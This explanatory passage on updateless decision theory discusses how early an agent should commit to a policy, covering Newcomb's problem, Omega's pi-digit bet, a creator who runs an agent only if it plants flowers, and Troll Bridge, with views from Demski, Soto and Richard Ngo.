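Suppose the predictor has time for g(n) steps, fewer than n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), she can reproduce the agent's choice of program and will respond to it. One-boxing therefore looks better to the agent when it makes that choice, so it chooses a program that one-boxes. The agent can calculate the contents of the box later, but the program doesn't use the answer. If the predictor fills the box whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95% and average about $1,000,050. If she puts in an amount proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the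 agent does best to one-box every time.

An early choice can also determine whether the agent exists. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it decides to plant them. If it first learns from its sense data that it exists, the creator's decision looks settled, and the agent may see no reason to plant them.

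The method also determines whether the agent should pay when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss. The agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps, even if the agent can easily calculate it later. If f(n) steps are enough, the agent already knows that it won't receive the prize, so it refuses.

### How early is too early

An agent that chooses earlier leaves more facts undecided, so it can benefit from more commitments, but it also has less time to form sensible beliefs. Suppose a predictor can follow the first million steps of an agent's reasoning, calculating Omega's digit takes 10,000 steps, and the agent's beliefs about both problems become sensible after 1,000 steps.

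| Steps before choosing a policy | Newcomb's problem | Omega's request for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| 5,000 | One-boxes | Pays |
| 100,000 | One-boxes | Refuses if the digit is unfavourable |
| 10 million | Two-boxes | Refuses if the digit is unfavourable |

Here the agent does best to choose its policy after about 5,000 steps. If its beliefs took 50,000 steps to become sensible, no moment would work for Omega's game. The agent also has to pick the moment before it knows which of these problems it will face. Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it depends on choosing f carefully and gives no guidance on how to do so.

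One reader proposes that the agent look for problems like Omega's at the very beginning and decide what to do as soon as one appears. Demski replies that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise these problems. *Predictable Exploration* suggests choosing policies that respond to only a few key beliefs, so that the policies are small enough to compare early. It leaves open which of these policies would be sensible.

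An early choice may also bind the agent to a policy it would reject after more thought. The chosen program can look for better policies and imitate them, but nothing guarantees that it will do so sensibly. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier plans, but doubts that this method will produce one. UDT1.01's commitments are easier to override, though that gives a weak predictor less to rely on.

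In Troll Bridge, choosing a policy earlier only postpones the failure. As long as f(n) grows with n, an agent with enough time finds the proof against crossing before it makes that choice.

Richard Ngo suggests adding another stage, in which an even earlier state of the agent decides how the early state should choose. Soto answers that this gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves more decisions to the state that knows least. He thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent can't know which facts it should ignore unless it thinks about them or starts with a lucky prior. Demski would look to human intuitions about which facts to ignore. An AI that ignores too much might give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.
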